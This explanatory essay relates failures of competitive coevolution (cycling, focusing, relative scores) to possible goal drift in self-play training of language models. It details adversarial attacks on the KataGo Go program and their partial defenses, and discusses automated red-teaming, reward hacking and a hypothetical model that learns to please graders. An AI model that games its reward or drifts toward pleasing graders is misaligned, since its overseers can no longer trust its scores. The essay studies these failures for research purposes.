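# What failures of competitive coevolution predict about goal drift in adversarial self-play

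## Competitive coevolution, self-play and the meaning of goal drift

Competitive coevolution is a form of evolutionary search that scores each candidate solution in contests against other candidates that are also evolving. Computer scientists began using it in the early 1990s to find good designs, game strategies and robot controllers, often without first having to define "good". It also failed in characteristic ways, which they have documented ever since. Self-play, in which a model's opponents, partners or task-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself, has much the same structure. Researchers now use self-play to train large language models, so the failures of coevolution may predict failures in these models. The most serious possible failure is goal drift, a lasting change during training in what a system's behaviour aims at, away from designer intent (what the people who set up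 the training want the finished system to do).

### From fixed tests to evolving ones

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem. It scores every candidate, discards the low scorers and refills the population with offspring of the survivors. The offspring combine parts of their parents and carry a few random changes, called mutations. Scores tend to rise over many generations, but the search may not find the best solution. The scoring rule is called the fitness function, and in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm it stays the same throughout.

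Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, let the scoring change. He was looking for short sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. For sixteen items, human designers had reduced the number of steps from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis first ran an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each network by the share of test sequences it sorted correctly. The best network needed 65 steps, which only matched the 1962 record. He saw two reasons for this. First, the population would settle on a local optimum, a decent design that it could not improve without first making it worse. Second, after the first few generations almost every viable network passed almost every test, so the tests no longer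 separated the better networks from the worse.

Hillis then evolved the tests as well. He called this second population parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, and it scored a point for every test that the network at the same spot on a grid failed. When a flawed design became common, tests that exposed its flaw multiplied, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. The best network now needed 61 steps, still one more than the human record. Hillis had also given his networks a head start by building in 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs start with.

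A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to show whether a sixteen-item network works. Hillis could therefore check a winning network without relying on the parasites.

Many later users of coevolution had no such check, and some were drawn to the method because it didn't require one. In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on how coevolving programs behave, Cartlidge (2004) asks how anyone would define a fitness function for tennis ability. A contest removes the need for one, because the experimenter only has to see which of two players wins. But the resulting score is relative, since it depends on which opponents are present, and Cartlidge traces all the main troubles of coevolution to this. The thesis already uses the term "self-play" for a single population whose members compete with one another.

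### Arms races and how they end

The idea behind these experiments comes from biology. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage, such as greater speed in a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result can be runaway escalation. A lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

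Escalation is only one part of their account, and they did not hold that most evolutionary change comes from arms races. They also listed four ways in which a race can turn out in the long run:

- One side drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches an optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both sides reach a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees have done.
- The race has no stable end and cycles continuously.

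An engineer would want steady improvement on both sides, but none of the four outcomes provides it. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares algorithms on simulated predator and prey robots, uses the same list and reports that early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in the endless cycle.

Unlike in nature, a losing side in most evolutionary algorithms cannot die out, because the population size is fixed. If its members lose every contest, they all have the same score, and selection cannot favor any of them. Experimenters have documented five failures. In cycling, the players abandon and rediscover the same strategies without lasting improvement. In focusing, they improve only where current opponents test them, while their other skills decay. In disengagement, one side wins every contest and the learning signal disappears. In mediocre stable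 states, both sides keep scoring well enough that neither improves. The fifth failure, collusion, can occur where the players produce one another's rewards.

### Three kinds of AI training

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. Self-generated opponents came first, in games such as Go, StarCraft and Dota, where a program can play repeatedly against copies of itself. As *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out, the rules of these games fix the legal moves and the objective. In the language-model version, the tasks are self-generated. One model, the proposer, sets problems at the edge of what another, the solver, can do, and the solver trains on them. No game rules determine who has won. Some designs use a grounded reward, which is checked against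 something outside the players, such as the result of running a program. Others, such as R-Zero, have no external verifier, and R-Zero's proposer is rewarded according to how consistently the solver answers.

In automated red-teaming, the attacker-defender form, one model writes prompts meant to draw harmful or forbidden output from another, and developers train the second model to withstand them. This is close to Hillis's arrangement, with prompts in place of test sequences. Lehman (2019) suggested in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that evolution's ability to produce variety could similarly help find situations that expose hidden flaws in trained systems. He cited earlier work that had evolved a diverse set of images that reliably fooled a vision network.

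Finally, AI systems help build later AI systems by writing code, generating training data and judging outputs. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. This process need not involve competition. It resembles coevolution mainly in that each version inherits from the one before, so predictions drawn from contests apply to it less directly.

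### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Most of this training runs on reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number (the reward), and an update shifts the model's internal weights so that high-reward outputs become more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the quantity to be raised as

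J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, τ for one possible output, p_θ(τ) for the probability that the model produces it, and R(τ) for its reward. The sum is simply the average reward the model can expect. Changing the weights does not change what a given output earns. It changes how often the model produces that output.

A widely used way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how good an answer the model could be expected to give. GRPO drops that network. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is

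A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Answers above the average become more probable, answers below it less so. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which two are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every answer equals the average. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which implementations treat as zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

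GRPO keeps its updates small in two ways. It limits how much an update can gain from changing the probability of any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it penalizes moving away from a reference model, typically the one that training started from. Shen and colleagues note that DAPO, a popular variant, removes the penalty on the grounds that long reasoning training is supposed to take the model far from its starting point.

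The "relative" in GRPO's name means that it compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question, not with an opponent's play. If the reward comes from running a program, the underlying score is absolute, as it was with Hillis's 65,536 tests. The training becomes coevolutionary only when the reward or the questions come from another model that is also changing. For goal drift, it matters more that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the tone and habits of a winning answer become more likely along with its reasoning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that traits that aren't part of the reward can become more or less common in this way, and that the change follows the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology.

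### Three questions that "drift" runs together

Take a proposer and a solver that train each other in mathematics. At least three different things can go wrong.

The solver may stop getting better at mathematics, which an outside exam would show. This wastes money but doesn't make the solver more dangerous.

The score may stop measuring the task. Rewards may keep climbing while the solver's answers get no better, perhaps because the proposer has settled on questions with predictable answers. AI researchers call this problem reward hacking, and Lehman's paper collects cases of it from evolutionary experiments. His representative example is Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures. Sims rewarded forward motion, hoping to evolve walking, but got tall, rigid bodies that toppled or somersaulted forward. Lehman writes that experimenters usually patch the fitness function and try again, which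 may only open up another exploit. He adds that they seldom report such episodes, because they happen before the polished experiment begins. The published record probably understates how common they are.

Only a change in the system's aims counts as goal drift in the sense defined above. For example, training might leave a model disposed to produce whatever would please a grader, even in work where no grader is present.

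The questions about skill, score and aims can have different answers. Sims's falling creatures exploited a bad score, but their aims hadn't changed, since a tall rigid body has none. A model's aims could also shift while its skill and score both went up. So an experiment that shows cycling or a hacked reward does not by itself show goal drift, and most of the classic coevolution experiments used players far too simple to have aims that could drift. Those experiments provide direct evidence about skill and score, but they suggest at most a mechanism for changes in aims, and researchers would still have to look for its effect in language models.

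*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, for agents that depart from an assigned goal within one long task, without retraining.

### How far the analogy reaches

The comparison between coevolution and modern self-play rests on three shared features. First, scores are relative wherever the players judge or test one another. Second, the opponent keeps changing. *DARC* (2026) proves, for a deliberately simple model of proposer and solver, that one update to the solver can turn the proposer's best next step into a harmful one. Third, each version inherits from its predecessor, so uncorrected changes are passed on. A sorting network's offspring copies most of its parents' design, and a language model's next checkpoint (a saved copy at one point in training) starts from the last one's weights.

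However, classical evolution makes random changes and keeps those that score well, whereas reinforcement learning calculates which direction of change should raise the reward and moves that way. Lehman left open whether evolutionary methods have different safety problems because they don't formally follow a gradient. Some evolutionary methods come close to doing so. The robots in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* evolved by a method that makes 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, estimates from their scores which direction increases fitness, and shifts the parent that way. The difference in population size may matter more. Hillis evolved tens of thousands of networks at once, while self-play often trains one or two models, which leaves less variety to fall back on when a strategy fails.

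The starting points also differ. Hillis's networks began at random, apart from 32 given comparisons, while a language model begins with many skills and habits learned from human text. If developers keep the penalty for diverging from the reference model, training stays close to those skills and habits. This could make a model harder to push toward the bizarre solutions that evolved programs find. But starting from a pretrained model also gives selection more traits to amplify. Soubki and colleagues found that a trait can spread only if some of the model's outputs already show it, and a pretrained model's outputs show many traits, including flattery.

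Finally, designers can stop a run, change the reward or go back to an earlier checkpoint. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey of self-improving AI describe methods in which an automatic signal drives the improvement but people still audit the results. Researchers running evolutionary experiments could intervene too, as they did in Lehman's account of endless patching, but they first needed a visible symptom, such as a creature falling over. A relative score may not provide one, because two players that improve at the same pace have the same win rate against each other as two players that have stopped improving.

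## Why beating the current opponent does not show progress

Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running just to stay where she is. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed her for a theory of extinction after finding that a species' chance of dying out does not fall as it gets older. He suggested that this was because its competitors, predators and prey keep adapting too. Miconi (2007) points out in *The Road to Everywhere* that staying in the same place meant staying alive in this theory. The theory left room for species to improve in the long run.

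Cliff and Miller (1995), who evolved simulated predators and prey, used the term for a measurement problem. Each side's adaptations change the conditions under which the other side scores, so neither a rising nor a flat graph of scores over time can show whether either side is getting better. For example, predators might catch 50% of the prey in generation 100 and 70% in generation 500 even though they have become slower, because the prey have slowed down even more. Cartlidge concludes that coevolution makes the usual graph of fitness over time obsolete.

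One way to check for progress is to match players against opponents from earlier generations. Dawkins and Krebs imagined modern predators hunting prey from the Eocene, an epoch that ended about 34 million years ago. If there has been an arms race, we might at first expect the modern predators to catch this prey easily, even though they may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey. Biologists can't run this contest, but programmers can, because they can save a copy of each generation's best player. Cliff and Miller proposed testing current players against their opponents' ancestors. Such tests expose some false progress, but they don't show whether the players have got better at the game or only at beating one particular family of opponents.

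### Local, historical and global progress

"Better" is hard to define. Miconi imagines a player A that defeats every opponent except Z, which loses to everyone except A. If winning the direct contest makes a player better, then Z is better than A, and replacing A with Z would be progress. Few people running such a search would want that. Miconi argues that two players can only be compared through their results against a common set of opponents, and that the choice of this set matters as much as the method of adding up the results.

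He distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used to measure them. A new player shows local progress if it does better than its ancestors against the current opponents, historical progress if it does better against all the opponents the search has met so far, and global progress if it does better against all possible opponents. Selection directly produces only local progress, so historical or global progress needs some further cause.

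Suppose a game has 200 possible opponents. A search has met 40 of them, and 10 of those are still in play:

| Opponents | Old player beats | New player beats |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 current ones | 5 | 8 |
| All 40 met so far | 24 | 28 |
| All 200 possible ones | 120 | 90 |

The new player has made local and historical progress, but it has become worse at the game. Anyone watching the run could fill in only the first two rows, because a real game has too many possible opponents to test. The usual substitute is to test the player against players from separate runs, which have different histories. Miconi and Channon recommend this in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, and *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* also uses it. According to the second paper, the early robot experiments that ended in cycling began with real progress, followed by "apparent progress", in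 which robots got better against their current opponents but worse against strategies those opponents would later adopt.

Experimenters can turn local progress into historical progress by scoring each new candidate against an archive of past opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a recent example, Digital Red Queen, in which language models evolve small programs that compete to survive inside a virtual machine. Each new program competes against all the earlier champions.

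Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress. Miconi cites a 1998 experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with predator and prey robots. Robots evolved with an archive of past opponents were clearly better at beating their own ancestors than robots evolved without one. But in some settings, the robots evolved without an archive won when the two kinds competed. This is probably because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing archive, so selection increasingly fits the robots to one fixed history and new opponents have less influence.

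The computer scientist Sevan Ficici proved a similar result. If "better" means a higher average score, a search can make perfect historical progress and still move away from the best player, at least temporarily. Miconi adds that "temporarily" may mean until the search has tried everything. Some other definitions of "better" avoid the problem, including one based on the Nash equilibrium, a strategy against which no other strategy scores higher than it scores against itself. Under this definition, a champion that loses its place never regains it, so the search never has to backtrack. But such an equilibrium is only guaranteed to exist if players can choose at random among several strategies.

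Historical progress means beating earlier opponents from the same run, while global progress means improving against opponents in general. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, compares mistaking the first for the second to testing a model on its own training data. This mistake is still easy to find. For example, *ARAC* (2025), which presents a method for training teams of agents in adversarial games, credits self-play with making the agents more robust to diverse opponents. The supporting graphs show later versions beating earlier versions from the same run, which is evidence of historical progress at most.

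*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained by self-play was entered on the public ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game. It held the top place in one-on-one play for two months and beat the strongest humans and earlier bots. Wins against these outside opponents are much better evidence of global progress than wins in self-play, although nobody had trained those opponents to look for the agent's weaknesses.

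### The numbers game

In most games, nobody knows the players' true strength, so nobody can tell how far a relative score differs from it. Watson and Pollack (2001) avoided this problem in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* by inventing games in which the players are numbers. In the simplest version, a player is a string of 100 bits, and its value is the number of ones. When two players meet, the one with the higher value wins. Offspring copy their parent's bits, with a small chance of a random change to each bit.

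Two populations evolve side by side. A player's score is the number of opponents it beats in a sample from the other population, and selection uses only this score. The experimenters can also count the ones in each player, so they can compare its perceived performance with an external measure, which they can't do in chess or a robot chase.

Once a player is good, most mutations make it worse. In a string with 80 ones and 20 zeros, a random change is four times as likely to remove a one as to add one. A population therefore stays good only while selection removes the players that mutation has damaged, and selection depends only on the relative score.

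In this version of the game, the winner of a contest always has the higher value, but a population's win rate can still rise while its average value falls. If one population's average falls from 90 ones to 80 while the other's falls from 90 to 70, the first population's win rate goes up. Watson and Pollack found that populations could oscillate and fail even without intransitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Researchers had tended to blame coevolution's failures on that property, and Watson and Pollack also built a version of the game that has it.

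Another version produces focusing, the decay of skills that current opponents don't test. Each player has several numbers, which you can think of as separate skills, and a contest depends only on the number where the two players differ most.

Suppose each player has ten numbers, and the winner of a match is the player with the higher number in the place where the two differ most. Player A has 60 in first place and 50 in the other nine, a total of 510. Player B has 66 in first place and 45 in the other nine, a total of 471. All the current opponents have 50 in the last nine places and differ only in the first. A beats every opponent whose first number is below 60. B beats all of those and also the opponents with exactly 60, because its lead of 6 in first place is larger than its deficit of 5 in each of the others. B beats A for the same reason, despite its lower total.

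Selection will therefore favor B, which has given up 45 points across nine skills to gain 6 in one. Even a very strict standard would pick it. Pareto dominance ranks one player above another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, and against the current opponents B passes that test. The cost appears when the opposition changes. An opponent with 62 in first place, 45 in second and 50 in the rest loses to A and beats B. (This takes at least three numbers per player. With two, the larger difference always outweighs the smaller one, so the player with the higher total wins.)

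Although this game is artificial, it is relevant to real problems because Bucci and Pollack (2003) proved that a large class of coevolution problems has the same form, in which players are points in a space of several dimensions and each contest compares their coordinates. They also tested the effects of intransitivity and of focusing, in which players lose skills that no current opponent tests. Contrary to expectation, focusing in a fully transitive game could harm coevolutionary algorithms more than intransitivity did. A search for rock-paper-scissors loops in a training run could therefore find nothing while the players were steadily losing skills.

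### Beating superhuman Go programs with a weak player

If self-play improves only what the current opponent tests, then even the strongest programs it produces should have untested weaknesses. Go is a demanding place to look for them because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the programs' entire training was aimed at beating an opponent. There were also theoretical reasons to expect few weaknesses. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, and Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games become more transitive as players get better.

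Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, together with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search, counted in "visits" per move, largely determines how well it plays. The attacking program, called the adversary, had a similar design but trained only against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of each game and could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before the strong ones.

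The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this, and the adversary then lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a deeper weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of its own stones that form a ring. The adversary leads it into building such a group and then captures the whole group. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits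 per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It is much like the player Z that Miconi had imagined fifteen years earlier, which loses to nearly everyone but beats the champion. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it lost to the adversary, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

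One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer, in one case after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. Go players had been using KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, because ordinary strong opponents, human or machine, had not played that way.

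### Attempts to defend the programs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, 0.08% at first, from hand-written positions that contained the dangerous rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 network trained with this defense, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

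Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was to blame. They then trained new adversaries, or retrained old ones, against each defended program:

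| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (a different weakness) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, against the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

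The rates aren't strictly comparable because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time. All but one used some form of the ring attack. The exception exploited a previously unknown fault, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The nine-round experiment fits Miconi's distinction closely. With a modest amount of search, the defender could typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, so it was making historical progress. But a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The defender had learned to handle the ring attacks it had met but not ring attacks in general, although they look much alike to a human and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them.

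The defenses still helped. The same new adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, and its training stalled there. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending did. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining vulnerability.

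The transformer has the same weakness despite being a very different network, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may explore too little, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings, as one would expect from the numbers game. But the researchers reached this explanation by elimination, and the weakness might instead come from deep learning more generally. The study did not test self-play directly by comparing KataGo with an equally strong program trained another way, such as against a varied population of opponents.

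These win rates describe networks from 2024 and earlier, so a current version of KataGo might fare differently. The attack is still a standard example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites it as evidence that programs trained in games with other agents are open to attack, and presents MADRID, a method that searches, without first training an adversary, for situations a program handles badly. A search of this kind that used less compute would help with the compute-heavy half of the nine-round experiment. The Generals.io agent of 2026 came from self-play without a population of varied opponents. Its two months at the top of the ladder do not show that it would withstand a trained adversary, because KataGo had a similar record against ordinary opponents before anyone trained an adversary against it.

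### Skill and aims in the Go results

KataGo's reward was sound, because the rules of Go determine who has won and neither player can influence them. People saw that it beat its earlier versions and every human, and wrongly concluded that it had no serious weaknesses. The training score accurately measured how well KataGo did in its training games, but the safety of a large ring of stones hardly ever decided those games.

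The Go results are strong evidence that self-play can leave a large gap in skill that the training score does not reveal, but they are not evidence of goal drift. While KataGo was playing into the trap, its network predicted a win with over 99% confidence, so its moves make sense as an attempt to win based on a badly wrong estimate. If its goal had drifted, we would expect it to do something like regularly lose games in order to capture stones, even when its estimates were accurate, and nobody has reported that.

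The Go experiments are relevant to whether anyone would notice goal drift. If a language model's aims changed in a way that affected its behavior only in situations its training partners never produced, its score against those partners would stay the same, as KataGo's did. The experiments don't show how likely such a change is.

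## Cycling and forgetting

In rock-paper-scissors, players can beat every opponent they train against without improving. Suppose each new player trains only against the latest one. If the first player always throws rock, the second learns to throw paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock. Each new player always beats its training opponent, but the fourth is identical to the first. This happens because the game is intransitive, which means that paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors.

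Suppose instead that each new player trains against the average of all earlier players. George Brown proposed this procedure, called fictitious play, in 1951. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If the earlier players consist of r rocks, p papers and s scissors, rock's total score against them is s − p, paper's is r − s, and scissors' is p − r.

If the collection starts with a single rock, the best reply is paper, which scores 1. Against one rock and one paper, paper still scores 1 and scissors scores 0, so the third player is another paper. Paper and scissors then tie at 1. If ties go to the throw that has just caught up, the search adds three scissors, then three rocks, then three papers, and so on. After 12 players the collection holds 4 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors, and after 300 it holds 100, 101 and 99. The proportions approach the equal mixture, the game's Nash equilibrium,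 which no opponent can exploit.

However, only the collection as a whole plays the mixture. Player 300 still throws the same thing every time, so anyone who notices can always beat it. A developer who kept only the newest player would have gained nothing from the other 299.

Intransitivity can also make players worse. In one of the number games in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, each player has two numbers, and the contest is decided on the number where the two players are closest, with the higher value winning. Under this rule (1,6) beats (4,5), because their second numbers are closest and 6 is higher than 5. (4,5) also beats (2,4) on the second number. But (2,4) beats (1,6), because their first numbers are closest and 2 is higher than 1.

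A search that starts from (4,5) can therefore move to (1,6) and then to (2,4). Each new player beats the previous one, but (2,4) is lower than (4,5) in both numbers. The next winning move leads back to (4,5).

### Predator and prey robots

Real cycles are messier, but Nolfi and Floreano found one clear enough to follow from one generation to the next in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998). They simulated small wheeled robots in a walled arena 47 cm across. The predator had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but could sense things only within 3 or 4 cm, and not in every direction. If the predator touched the prey within the time limit, it scored 1 and the prey 0. Otherwise the prey scored 1 and the predator 0. Two populations of 100 evolved for 100 generations, with each robot facing the best opponents of the previous ten generations. They repeated the experiment ten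 times.

They then tested the best robot of every generation against the best opponents of every generation, past and future. Averaged over the ten runs, performance did not rise at all. In all of them the robots were rotating among the same four kinds of behavior:

- Predators that chase catch prey that wait by a wall, because the prey often sense them too late.
- Prey that keep moving fast escape predators that chase.
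- Predators that stay put and strike when the prey comes near catch fast-moving prey.
- Prey that wait by a wall are safe from predators that stay put.

In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58 and again in generation 98. The predators discovered the ambush in generation 10, gave it up after 28 generations, and found it again in generation 57. The prey usually switched first and forced the predators to follow.

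Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey switched strategies because their senses were too poor for them to refine the one they had. When they gave the prey a wide-angle camera, both sides improved over many generations without cycling. They also evolved the original robots in five arenas, most with obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a robot that loses this skill in a sudden change of strategy does worse immediately. Using these arenas helped in some runs, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations.

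They based their explanation of why simple strategies could win on a further test, in which they evolved new opponents from scratch against the best coevolved robots, one at a time. In three of the four settings, evolution quickly found a robot that beat the champion, even where the champion had come out of a long run of real progress. A strategy that worked against many opponents could still be beaten by some simple, specialized strategy.

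If every strategy can be beaten by another, a sophisticated all-round strategy helps a lineage less than a simple one that suits its current opponents and that a few mutations can turn into a different strategy. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that a cycle should then count as an optimal solution, since there is no general strategy for an algorithm to find. They also speculated that selection would favor lineages that switch easily, so that cycles would get shorter over time, but they did not show this.

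The robots' neural networks had only 20 or 30 connections, so learning a new strategy more or less overwrote the old one. A language model has room for many strategies and can switch between them depending on the situation. This should probably make it less prone to forgetting, but a purely relative score doesn't reward it for keeping a strategy that no current opponent tests.

### What an archive preserves

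The basic experiment already included a short memory of past opponents, since robots faced champions from the last ten generations, but it was too short. In the best run, fast-moving prey disappeared for about 22 generations and ambushing predators for about 19, so by the time each strategy came back, no robot was still training against it.

Nolfi and Floreano then drew the ten test opponents at random from all earlier generations. Rosin and Belew had introduced this kind of archive, called a hall of fame, the year before. A prey robot that gave up fast movement would now keep meeting old chasers and losing to them. The same kinds of strategy reappeared, but they lasted, and evolution refined them instead of starting again. Performance rose throughout the run and ended close to the maximum.

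The drawback is again that new opponents lose influence. By generation 100, the latest champion has only about a 10% chance of being among the ten opponents in a given test. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* and propose an algorithm without a separate archive. It removes a player only after the player has lost a set number of contests over its lifetime, so good old players stay in the population as opponents until newer ones have beaten them often enough.

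A population can also forget when its opponents haven't changed, simply because mutation damages good players faster than selection can copy them. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that half the predators and half the prey play the equilibrium strategy, so that a quarter of all possible pairings consist of two such players. If selection raises each half to 60%, the share of such pairings rises to 36%. Mutation must then leave at least 25/36 of the copied pairs intact, or about 69%, for the population to hold on to its quarter. (The actual theorem takes the worst case over all the ways of making up that quarter.)

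If mutation is weak enough, the chance of losing the equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the population grows. This is reassuring for a population of thousands, but provides little reassurance for self-play with one or two language models.

### Four algorithms compared

Nolfi returned to predators and prey 27 years later with Paolo Pagliuca. Their *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares four ways of choosing opponents. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps, including any steps spent on testing. The robots were again simulated, in an arena three meters square, and had larger neural networks with some memory of recent events.

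The Archive algorithm is the ordinary hall of fame. Maxsolve* limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes a member if some other member does at least as well against opponents from every period of the run. Archive* makes the archive more varied by evolving ten separate populations that all add their champions to it.

Generalist has no archive, and each side keeps 80 parents. Every 20 generations, the algorithm copies ten of them at random and picks the ten opponents that do best against them. The copies evolve against only those ten opponents, then face all 80. A copy enters the population only if it outperforms one of the worst parents on this wider test. This filters out robots that have only learned to beat their ten training opponents, much as machine-learning researchers check a model on data held back from training.

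To compare the results, Nolfi and Pagliuca played the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from each of the 40 runs. Scores run from 0 to 1, with quick captures earning the predator more and the prey less:

| Algorithm | Parents per side | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 1 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
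| Generalist | 80 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Generalist beat each of the other three by a statistically significant margin, and Archive* beat Archive. The difference between Archive and Maxsolve* could be due to chance. All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so without setbacks. With Archive and Maxsolve*, the final robots did steadily better against older opponents only when those opponents came from the last four of the run's ten phases.

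Generalist's filter may well explain its performance, but the ranking also follows the number of parents, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Testing a version of Archive with 80 parents would help to distinguish these explanations.

Even Generalist's champions had odd weaknesses. One predator was generally effective, but a particular prey robot could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. KataGo failed in a similar way on a larger scale.

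### Leagues and the shape of games

Researchers in game-playing AI developed their own form of archive, called the league. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against a pool of its past versions and "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Cycling was a practical concern for AlphaStar, which Benford and Lehre list among the systems in which researchers have observed cycling or instability.

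A related method, policy-space response oracles, plays all the stored players against one another and computes the equilibrium mixture from their scores. It then trains a new player against that mixture and adds it to the store. An old player that does worse than another against every opponent gets no weight in the mixture. This avoids one drawback of the hall of fame, where weak early champions take up as much training time as strong ones.

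The theory behind these methods asks how much of a game is a matter of skill and how much is rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the payoffs of a symmetric zero-sum game split into two parts:

payoff of i against j = f(i) − f(j) + c(i, j)

Here f(i) is player i's average result against everyone, which works like a rating. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part, and it averages to zero for every player. Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If each player scores 0 against itself, the averages are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A would beat C by 2 on ratings alone, but the cyclic part shifts the result 3 points toward C, so C wins by 1.

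Training against the latest opponent works well when players' ratings mostly determine who wins. In a purely cyclic game, every player has the same average result, so no single player can improve on it. A group of players can still improve by covering more of the cycle.

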